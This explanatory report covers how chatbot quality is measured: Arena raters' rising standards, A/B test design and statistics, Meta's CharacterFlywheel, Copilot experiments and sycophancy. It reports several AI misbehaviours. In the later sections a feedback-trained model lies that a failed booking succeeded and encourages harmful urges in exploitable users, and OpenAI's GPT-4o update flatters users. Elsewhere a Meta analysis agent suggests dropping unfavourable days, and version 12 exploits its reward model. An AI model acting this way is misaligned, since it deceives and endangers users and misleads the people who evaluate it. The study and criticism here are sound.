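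Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the verdicts with a simple threshold model. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum acceptable quality r. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls short, that is, if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose the answers deserve 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer. If that voter's threshold later rises to 7, the verdict on the same answers becomes "both are bad", although the first is still better by 2 points. Closer reading would have the same effect, because a voter who notices more flaws might give the answers 4 and 2. The votes can't separate these two changes, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu count either one as becoming pickier.

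From January to August 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change on average, with a margin of about 2 points either way over the whole period. If voters had simply become careless, the stronger model should have started to lose more often. In early 2023, its share fell by as much as 9.4 points, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and it only partly recovered. The finding that preferences held steady while standards rose therefore applies only to 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes.

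The threshold model also allows a less interesting explanation, that the answers really got worse. People might have asked harder questions, or providers might have changed the software around a fixed model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on groups of votes in which such changes were less likely:

| Votes on unchanged pairs | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All | 1.71 |
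| All, adjusted for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Two open models | 2.12 |
| Two models with a stable answer length | 1.16 |
| All, counting only changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |

The row on answer length can help reveal changes made around a fixed model, because a new system prompt or output limit would often change how much the model writes. Of 40 models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked, only 8 passed their strict test of stability, and the answers of one GPT-4 snapshot shrank by about 4% a month. Among the stable models, the rise in rejections was about a third smaller. Some of the overall rise may therefore reflect changes in how companies ran the models, but most of it also appears in the stable models.

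### Returning voters and newcomers

Rejections could also rise without anyone changing their mind, if enthusiasts left the site and sceptics replaced them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this by comparing each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters active over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter test used only the 11,642 votes from cases in which the same voter had judged the same pair more than a month apart. In those votes, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a wide margin of error.

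Newcomers also became harsher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and found that rejections rose by 1.25 points with each passing month. Experience on the site can't explain this, since these people had no earlier votes on record. They may have formed their expectations by using other AI products.

The change seems to build up slowly, since voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. This fits adaptation-level theory, an old idea in psychology that people judge things against a reference point formed by all their past experience. As AI improves, the reference point rises, and a model that stays the same looks worse.

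### Correcting for the judges

A provider that tracks ratings of its own model needs to subtract the effect of judges' changing standards. One way is to have people repeatedly judge a frozen system, so that a change in its scores reflects a change in the judges' standards. Suppose "both are bad" votes on comparisons involving a provider's model rise from 15% to 25% in six months. If they rise by 8 percentage points on comparisons between frozen models over the same period, the provider has only 2 points left to explain.

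Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most data. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to have got worse, and rejections on pairs that included the 18 models rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly changes in rejections on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted those changes. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

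This result is useful to providers, but it is weaker evidence that the voters caused the drift. The correction removes anything that affects all the models alike, including harder prompts or a change to the website, so its success shows only that the models shared the same drift.

Saved answers would make a stricter reference. If people judge the same two answers to the same prompt a year apart, a change in their judgments can't come from the prompts or the models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend this, and they also suggest asking which answer in each pair is better and whether it is acceptable. The acceptability label should carry a date, because a company that trains a model on such labels from several years is mixing different standards.

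The uncorrected figure still matters because an unchanged product will satisfy fewer people if they now expect more from AI. The product has not degraded by the earlier definition, but its provider may lose users anyway. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures lets a provider see whether to look for a fault or build something better.

### How strong is the evidence?

The log identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address. People in an office, university or family can share one address, so some "returning voters" may be different people. Shared addresses are also more likely than private ones to stay active for months, so they are more likely to be in the group that the within-voter test relies on. The newcomer test has the opposite weakness, because an experienced voter with a new address looks like a newcomer. The two tests agree, which is reassuring, but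 neither follows individual people.

The missing text of the prompts is a bigger problem. The log labels prompts by language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty, but two prompts with the same labels can be very different. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise under their standard assumption. That falls to 2.7 times if prompts in general influence votes more than the standard assumption allows. A set of recurring prompts was too small to settle the question. Its estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error that included zero.

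Frozen models also go out of date. Voters in August 2024 may have rightly rejected an old model's answers about recent events without having become pickier. This would affect all older frozen models together, so the frozen references wouldn't reveal it.

Timing also limits the conclusion. Half of the votes were on pairs that people had judged over about two months or less, so the long trend comes from joining many short ones. The average quality of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same period. The data ends in August 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown whether standards kept rising at the same rate. The study makes a good case that Arena's voters became harder to please in the period it covers, but its figure of 1.71 points a month should not be applied to other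 products or years.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which some people use a strong model and others a weak one, and then both groups rate the same saved answers. If the people who had used the strong model gave lower ratings, the likely reason would be their experience with better AI.

### The Gemini poll of November 2026

Complaints about Google's Gemini in the autumn of 2026 show why the distinction matters. After users on Reddit and elsewhere said it was getting "dumber", the website Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reported the results on 3 November in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were yes, just under 20% were no, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% came from people who didn't use Gemini. Excluding those non-users, nearly 65%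 of votes were yes.

Google can't tell from this poll what share of its users are unhappy. These readers chose to answer, and people with a complaint had more reason to do so. The margin of error of about 3 points for a random sample of that size therefore doesn't apply. The question also mentioned only decline, and the four answers account for all the votes, so anyone who thought Gemini had improved could say only that it hadn't got worse.

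The poll also cannot show whether Gemini changed. The readers knew which product they were judging and had to compare it with their memory of earlier months, and their standards may have risen in the meantime. Because the poll counts how many people reported a decline, not how large it was, a slight rise in everyone's expectations could lead a large majority to report honestly that an unchanged product had got worse. One reader's comment fits this explanation well. He said that Gemini was last competitive in December 2025 and that Claude Code, which he used every day at work, was now "miles ahead".

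Another reader's claim is easier to check. He said that Gemini's answers had become about five times less comprehensive because Google was using less computing power on them. Readers whose standards have risen might find an answer thin even if its length hasn't changed. People who have kept their old conversations could enter the same prompts again and compare the lengths, although a shorter answer wouldn't prove that Google had cut the computing power.

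The poll is still a good reason to investigate. Anthropic confirmed faults behind complaints about Claude in both 2025 and 2026, and users had noticed them before its tests detected them. "Gemini" also covers several models, subscription levels and apps, so a fault could affect some readers and not others.

A blind comparison could help settle the question. An outsider could collect Gemini answers that people saved in the spring, enter the same prompts today, and ask new voters to choose between the old and new answers without knowing which is which. The outsider would have to leave out prompts about current events. If voters preferred the old answers, Gemini would have got worse in some way, at least for those prompts. If they showed no preference or preferred the new answers, higher expectations would become the more likely explanation. Google could go further by running an earlier version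 alongside the current one and assigning real users to them at random.

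## How a randomised test on live users is run

An A/B test assigns users at random to the current version of a product or a new one, and compares the two groups over the same period. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 15 online platforms collected at a workshop, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

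Suppose a provider has built a faster version of its chatbot and wants to know whether to release it.

### Planning the test

The provider starts with a hypothesis, a prediction that the results could contradict. Here it predicts that faster answers will make more people come back on a second day, so the main measure is the share of users who do. It also chooses guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. One is the share of users who click thumbs-down at least once during the test, normally about 2%. The provider has to choose these measures before it sees any results, because almost any version will look better on at least one measure if there are enough to pick from.

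Software then assigns users to groups, commonly by combining each account number with the name of the test and scrambling the result into a number from 0 to 99. Users who get 0 to 9 keep the current version as the control group, those who get 10 to 19 receive the new version, and everyone else stays outside the test. The same account always produces the same number, so nobody switches versions during the test. If the software chose a version separately for each message, the provider couldn't tell which version had made a person come back or stay away. Providers don't usually tell users which group they are in (a later section discusses consent).

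Without a control group, the provider would have to compare the new version's results with earlier ones. Suppose 1.7% of users clicked thumbs-down in the week before the test, and 2.2% of users with the new version did so during the test week. The new version could have caused this rise of 0.5 percentage points, but so could a news story barely covered in the model's training data, the start of the school term, or rising expectations of AI. All of these affect the control group too. If 2.0% of the control group clicked thumbs-down during the test week, outside events explain 0.3 points of the rise, and only the remaining 0.2 points could be due to the new version.

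A control group can't correct for a change in users' standards that the new version itself causes. If several weeks of better answers make people harder to please, their ratings will understate the improvement.

### How many users it takes

For a measure that is a share of users, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual share and d is the smallest change the provider wants to detect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes the rule as widely used in universities and industry. The 16 comes from a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

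To detect a rise in thumbs-down from 2% to 2.2% of users, p is 0.02 and d is 0.002:

n = 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² = 78,400

The provider needs about 80,000 users in each group. Detecting a rise half as large, to 2.1%, would take four times as many. If each group gets 10% of the traffic, a product with a million weekly users can supply 100,000 people a week to each, while one with 100,000 weekly users can supply only 10,000, enough to detect a rise to about 2.6%. Rare harms need far larger groups, which is one reason providers look for them in other ways.

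Many changes affect only some users, and including the rest in the analysis makes the effect harder to detect. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) calls this dilution. Suppose the new version changes only how the chatbot reads uploaded images, and one user in ten uploads any. If thumbs-down rises from 2% to 2.2% among those users, it rises by only 0.02 percentage points overall, and the provider would need 7.8 million people in each group to detect it. Analysing only people who upload images reduces this to about 78,000 of them in each group, which means assigning 780,000 users to each group. This method works only if the new version doesn't affect who uploads an image.

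The provider also fixes the duration in advance, preferably in whole weeks, because people use a chatbot differently at weekends. The platforms in the workshop typically ran experiments for three days to three months. Extending a test because the result is not yet significant raises the risk of a false alarm, as does checking for significance every day.

### Checking and acting on the results

Before looking at any outcome, the provider counts the people in each group. Suppose it assigned 160,000 users with equal chances but has data for 80,900 in the control group and 79,100 in the other. Chance typically moves each count by only about 200, so a gap this large would occur in fewer than one test in 100,000. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) calls this a sample ratio mismatch and lists faulty assignment and lost usage data among its causes. For example, if the new version sometimes crashes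 before it can send a record, the people who had the worst experience are missing from the data, and the group looks happier than it was. Adding more users won't fix this, so the provider has to find the cause and usually has to run the test again.

If the split is sound, the provider compares the groups. For example, if each group has 80,000 people, and 1,600 in the control group and 1,760 in the other give a thumbs-down, the rates are 2.0% and 2.2%. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.34. The analysis counts people rather than clicks because one person can click many times, and those clicks are not independent evidence.

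By its own rule, the provider should not release this version, even if more people came back. If the estimated rise were instead 0.1 points, with a range from −0.04 to 0.24, it would not be statistically significant, but the test would not have ruled out the 0.2-point rise that worried the provider. A safer rule is to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and release the version only if the whole range lies below it.

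When a version passes, the provider widens the release in stages, perhaps to 25%, 50% and then all users, and watches for faults that appear only under a heavier load. It may also keep a small random group, called a holdout, on the old version for months to measure lasting effects.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta used A/B tests to improve a chatbot over many versions. The model powers Meta's AI characters, which people create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta wanted to make the characters more engaging. It built versions 1 to 7 before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released versions 8 to 15 between August 2024 and April 2025.

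Engagement is a statistic about many people's behaviour, and the usual training methods can't calculate how a small change to the model's weights would alter it. Meta therefore trained a reward model as a substitute. Annotators read conversations and chose the more engaging of two replies, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. Meta then trained the chat model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. After each release, Meta collected new conversations and repeated the process.

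In each A/B test, Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and measured engagement over seven days. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person engaged. If Yᵢd is 1 when person i engaged in period d and 0 otherwise, then for n people and D periods

breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1/D) Σd Yᵢd]

Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. If Sᵢ is person i's total for the week, and Aᵢ is 1 when that total is above zero and 0 otherwise, then

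depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

Meta reported each result as a lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeded the control group's. Seven of the eight releases had a positive lift on both measures, with maximums of 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These are three of the eight:

| Version | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.47% | 18.2% |
| 12 | 0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | 8.8% | 11.2% |

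Some of the gains came from new features. Letting characters produce images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them add images unprompted was the main cause of a further 2.1% rise in version 10. The focus on engagement also made the model worse at mathematics, which these tests would not have shown. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built from. That may not matter to someone chatting with a character, but it would matter in a general assistant.

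In an offline test on prompts from user traffic, the reward model had preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful releases had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from people Meta had asked to test the characters, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training against the reward model had gone too far. A reward model is reliable only for replies like those it learned from, and a chat model trained against it for long enough can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions.

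Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and tries to keep the win rate below 65% and ideally near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and had positive lifts. However, the limit is based on a single failure, version 12, which was mild given that it was tested against a version that had just made large gains. More generally, an unusually good offline score can be a reason for suspicion.

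User feedback was also hard to train on. Meta built models to predict whether a person would click thumbs-up, and found that people seldom did so after a clarifying question, even if they later approved of the answer it led to. The models therefore scored long answers above useful questions. Meta used such predictions to help select training examples, but did not train its AI directly to maximise them.

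### An average over people who engaged

Depth leaves out everyone who didn't engage, and the new version helps to determine who they are. The groups that Meta assigned at random are comparable, but the engaged people within them may not be. Consider 100 people in each group, with each period lasting a day:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20 people, 4 days and 30 messages each | 20 people, 5 days and 30 messages each |
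| Casual users | 20 people, 1 day and 10 messages each | 10 people, 1 day and 10 messages each |
| Breadth | 100 / 700 = 14.3% | 110 / 700 = 15.7% |
| Depth | 800 / 40 = 20 | 700 / 30 = 23.3 |
| Messages per person assigned | 8 | 7 |

The new version has driven away half of the casual users, and nobody sends more messages than before. Depth still rises by 17%, because the users who left had been lowering the average. Breadth also rises, by 10%, because the enthusiasts spread the same number of messages over more days.

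A better version can also lower depth. If it attracts 20 new people who send 5 messages each, and nobody else changes, depth falls from 20 to 15 messages per person. Other products have the same problem with ratios. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) gives the example of likes per video played. If a change raises likes by 5% and plays by 10%, the ratio falls by about 4.5%. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) warns that when a change affects the denominator, a rise in the ratio could mean more revenue or fewer active users.

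This probably doesn't explain Meta's largest gains. Depth rose by 18.2% with version 11, so total engagement could have fallen only if the number of people who engaged had dropped by more than 15%. That is possible but hard to reconcile with the rise in breadth. The doubt is more serious for smaller gains, and Meta could remove it by also reporting total engagement per person assigned to the group.

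None of these figures measures whether the extra engagement benefited anyone. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test, but the company had to withdraw it because it flattered users. The next section examines this case.

### GitHub Copilot: a contrast from work software

GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types, and unwanted suggestions interrupt the work, so more suggestions aren't necessarily better. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how the company replaced three models with one. Microsoft judged candidate models on 12 measures, including how many suggestions people accepted, dismissed or ignored, how much accepted code they kept, and how quickly suggestions appeared. Its A/B tests lasted 5 to 14 days, most of them at least 7. Microsoft named the target measures before each test and found no sample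 ratio mismatch in any of them.

The tests were especially useful for showing how much the results depended on the program around the model. When Microsoft changed only the model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the previous system, a result that might have led a team testing only the model to reject it. When Microsoft tested the same model together with four changes to the editor, dismissals were 10% lower than with the previous system. One of those changes stopped an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form, which by itself reduced dismissals by 22%.

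The 10% reduction in dismissals is weaker evidence than it looks. Its p-value was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but Microsoft had not adjusted its p-values for the number of measures or candidates. It completed tests of 20 candidates on 12 measures each, giving 240 results. If none of the candidates had changed anything, about 12 results would still have been significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of measures, which lowers it to about 0.004. The reduction in dismissals fails this stricter test, as Microsoft acknowledges. Suggestions also appeared 11% sooner, and that result passes easily.

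The winning candidate's result is probably partly due to luck, as with the best of several private variants on Arena, so a new test would give a fairer estimate of its performance.

In the test Microsoft used to approve an earlier stage, dismissals rose by 16%. Microsoft correctly reported no statistically significant regression, but the data were compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. Microsoft writes that the absence of a significant regression is necessary but not sufficient for release, and it also had its own staff try each candidate. In one round, two candidates passed every numerical criterion, but people using them found duplicated code, edits in the wrong place and too many suggestions. Microsoft turned such failures into a 19-case test that it now runs before the larger ones.

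AI tools make it easier to find a significant result by searching for one, because an analyst can now get each extra comparison in seconds instead of hours. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. One employee asked it whether there was "any 7-day period" with a significant result for the new version. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended dubious methods, such as removing days with unfavourable results. Meta audits the agent's sessions for such searches. Daley and colleagues accept open-ended searching for finding bugs, but say that launch decisions should rest on the measures, criteria and duration chosen before the test.

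### Offline gains that don't appear in use

A/B tests are slow and use up traffic, so companies want to predict their results from offline scores. Microsoft compared its five offline benchmarks with the live results of its Copilot candidates and found no correlation that remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Candidates that scored higher on one benchmark tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, perhaps because models that made more suggestions scored higher on it. Most comparisons included only 8 to 10 experiments, so Microsoft could have missed a real correlation.

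In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied 489 comparisons from 27 experiments at Meta on a chatbot that can use tools. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours. Each candidate model then answered the same 4,832 prompts, and they used its average classifier score to forecast whether engagement would rise or fall in the A/B test.

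The raw score was a poor forecast. Li and colleagues therefore used older experiments to fit a formula that combined it with other facts known before a test, such as whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower tier of capability than the current model. They fixed the formula and applied it to later experiments. The last eight of these provided 113 comparisons:

| | Raw score | Adjusted score |
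|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No significant change in the A/B test | 17 | 17 |

All 31 of the raw score's wrong-direction predictions concerned models from different tiers. It was right only once when comparing models across tiers, while the adjusted score was right in all 33 of its confident predictions. Most of the improvement came from including the tier, since the wrong-direction predictions returned when it was removed. For models in the same tier, the adjusted score was right in 25 of 42 confident predictions and the raw score in 23 of 40, a difference too small to establish an improvement. Comparisons within a tier were also more common, making up 78 of the 113.

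Five other offline evaluators that Meta was already using did worse than the adjusted score on a separate set of 157 comparisons. Even the best of the five was right in fewer than half of its confident predictions. Li and colleagues recommend using their score only to decide which candidates to test first, and keep A/B tests as the basis for launches.

A gain in offline tests can fail to appear in use because the test questions differ from what people ask, the new model is slower, or the improvement is too small for people to notice. When Microsoft surveyed some of Copilot's most active users during an internal trial of a new model, 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference in quality.

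### Effects that outlast the test

A week-long test may be too short to show how people will use a new version once they get used to it. Sigerson and colleagues report that novelty effects are common, and one platform in the workshop discards the first few days of data for this reason. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

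The long-term effect of a change can be the opposite of its short-term effect. When Facebook cut its notifications to the relevant ones, people initially spent less time on the site, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results, they put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. A chatbot provider that measures success by counting messages could mistake worse answers for an improvement, because a bad answer often prompts a follow-up question.

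Most of the workshop's participants considered such reversals rare. In 200 tests, Netflix compared the decision it would have made after two weeks with the one it would have made after two months, and the two matched in 95% of cases. But this evidence comes mainly from search, video and social media, and companies seldom run long tests except for major changes. Nobody has published a comparable set of long trials for chatbots, where people may take months to learn what to ask or how far to trust the answers.

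Short tests also include too many heavy users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is certain to appear in a seven-day test, while someone who uses it once a month has roughly a one-in-four chance. If the new version suits heavy users and confuses everyone else, its average result will be too favourable.

Companies can try to predict the long-term effect from early behaviour. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for changes that stay in place after the test. It outperformed existing methods on two experiments with more than a million WeChat users each. But such a forecast is reliable only if early behaviour keeps its past relationship with later behaviour, and Sigerson and colleagues describe how a company could break that relationship. If people who were active on day 7 have usually been active on day 60, a team might send everyone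 a notification on day 7, which would raise the early figure without making anyone more likely to stay. They conclude that a company needs at least a few long experiments to check its forecasts.

### Users who affect one another

An A/B test assumes that the version one person receives doesn't change what another person experiences. Meta's characters could easily break this assumption, because people share them. Suppose a new version raises engagement by 10% among the people who have it, partly by helping them create better characters. If people in the control group talk to those characters and their engagement rises by 4%, the test will show an increase of only about 6%.

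Shared training data can have a similar effect. If a company trains both versions on conversations from all users, the control group's model learns from the new version's users. But if the data is kept separate, Sigerson and colleagues note, each version learns under conditions that will no longer apply after launch.

For a workplace assistant, a provider can reduce the problem by assigning whole companies instead of individuals, so that colleagues who share documents get the same version. This makes the results less precise, because people in one company tend to behave alike, so a thousand employees provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated users.

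### Working without a control group

To keep a control group on an old version, the provider has to maintain two systems and, if the new version is better, withhold the improvement from that group. Many companies therefore keep long-term control groups only for their most important changes, and some release a new model to everyone at once. It is then hard to tell whether a rise in use came from the model or from the press coverage, advertising and seasonal demand around the launch.

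In August 2026, John Tribbia of Google proposed a way to estimate a new model's effect without a control group. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) relies on the fact that a model is rarely equally good at everything. Suppose raters give a new version 4.4 out of 5 for coding and 3.0 for writing. Someone who uses it 90% for coding experiences an average quality of 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 4.26, and someone who uses it 10% for coding experiences 3.14. In general, if wᵢc is the share of user i's activity in category c and qc is the version's rating in that category, the quality that person experiences is

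Qᵢ = Σc wᵢc qc

The method compares each user with the average for everyone on the same version, so advertising that reaches all users equally does not affect the result. It then checks whether people with higher scores use the product more, after allowing for their subscription and earlier activity. It uses activity shares from the weeks before the launch because people may move towards tasks the new version does well, and current shares would partly reflect that response.

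The main assumption is that nothing else makes coders' use change differently from writers' use. This is likely to fail at a launch. If a company has improved its model's coding, it will probably advertise to programmers, and their use could rise for that reason alone. The method also needs accurate ratings for each category and users whose habits stay fairly stable. If a new version is better by the same amount at everything, subtracting the average removes the whole improvement, so the provider could estimate its effect only by extrapolating from the differences between users.

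Tribbia has tested the method only on simulated data, covering 100,000 users over 26 weeks. It recovered 81% to 88% of the effect he had built into the number of active days, and about 102% after a correction for errors in measuring users' habits. For the risk that a user would leave, the uncorrected estimate was 36% too large, and the correction made it 58% too large. Because the simulated users obeyed the method's assumptions, these results can't show whether real users would. A company could test this by applying the method to a launch that also has a randomised control group and comparing the two estimates.

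## When users prefer answers that are bad for them

An A/B test can show which version of a chatbot people rate more highly or use more often. A provider that releases a version because it won such a test relies on an inference:

1. Users chose version A.
2. They would endorse that choice on reflection.
3. What they endorse is good for them.
4. It harms no one else.
5. So the provider should release version A.

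All of this is usually true of a change that only speeds up replies. The inference is much weaker when a change makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### A hard case for each step

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

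People do not always use a chatbot by choice. Some of the most dependent users kept coming back after saying they intended to manage on their own. An A/B test that measures return visits would count theirs in the chatbot's favour.

People may also reject a choice once they have seen its consequences. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many then told Claude they regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

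People can endorse, on reflection, things that are bad for them. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or similar falsehoods with Claude's encouragement. Some ended relationships or lost money, yet most kept believing. In a separate set of rated conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than usual. A defender of the inference could reasonably reply that nobody truly endorses a choice while mistaken about the facts. But then ratings alone can't establish endorsement, because deceived and well-informed users can give the same rating.

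An answer can be good for the user and bad for someone else. Suppose a chatbot assures a woman that she was right to shout at her brother. She feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up, but the test doesn't measure the effect on her brother, who might otherwise have had an apology.

A version may be unfit for release even if almost all users would choose it, endorse it and benefit from it. Suppose it gives slightly better advice to 98 of every 100 users but encourages the other two to return to a drug they had quit. The average rating will rise, and the two people harmed may give it some of the highest ratings.

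### Early warnings

Researchers knew before 2025 that training on approval could produce sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains, to test models trained to predict people's preferences. The models often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one.

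In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the model, acting as a therapist, about harmful urges, and it learned to encourage those urges in users who rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward the encouragement. The model identified them from how they described themselves and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

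Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate the users and deliberately made some of these simulated users easy to exploit. The experiment therefore shows what behavior training for approval can produce, but not how often real people would reward that behavior.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had already given it several major updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company reviewed each new version in four ways:

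- Offline evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and also covered questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Small A/B tests compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

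The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' ratings are a useful training signal, but they can make a model more flattering if they count for too much. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 9 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 6 and 9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, at 10.2 to 8.8. If both count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 16 to 15, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

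Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers then made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known inside the company as HH was the clear winner in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

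Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check and reported that HH felt off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the unease of some of its testers. It launched HH and later called the decision "the wrong call".

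The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

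OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's published account and the newspaper's agree on most of the events but differ in emphasis:

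| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B result | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and returned to it daily more often (four employees) |
| Testers' objections | Mainly tone and style, with a feeling that the behaviour was "slightly off" | Over-the-top validation and eagerness to prolong conversations |
| Discussion of sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel about it (three employees) |
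| Cause | Several changes combined, with user feedback probably amplifying the effect | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | One with "more balanced" responses | One that was also sycophantic |

The most important difference between the two accounts is how clearly anyone had identified the problem before launch. Both could be true if staff discussed sycophancy informally while the formal test notes mentioned only tone. Neither account settles the matter, because OpenAI has a reason to present the failure as a gap in its tests and some of the employees spoke anonymously.

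OpenAI's A/B test could hardly have exposed this fault, because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. At Meta, where the goal was engagement, a live test did reveal that version 12 had exploited its reward model, because the test measured what people did and the reward model only predicted what annotators would choose. Counting return visits would not have corrected OpenAI's error either if people came back for the flattery.

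Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A written standard did not affect the release because no test enforced it.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The best-known experiments suggest that users do prefer answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and they chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

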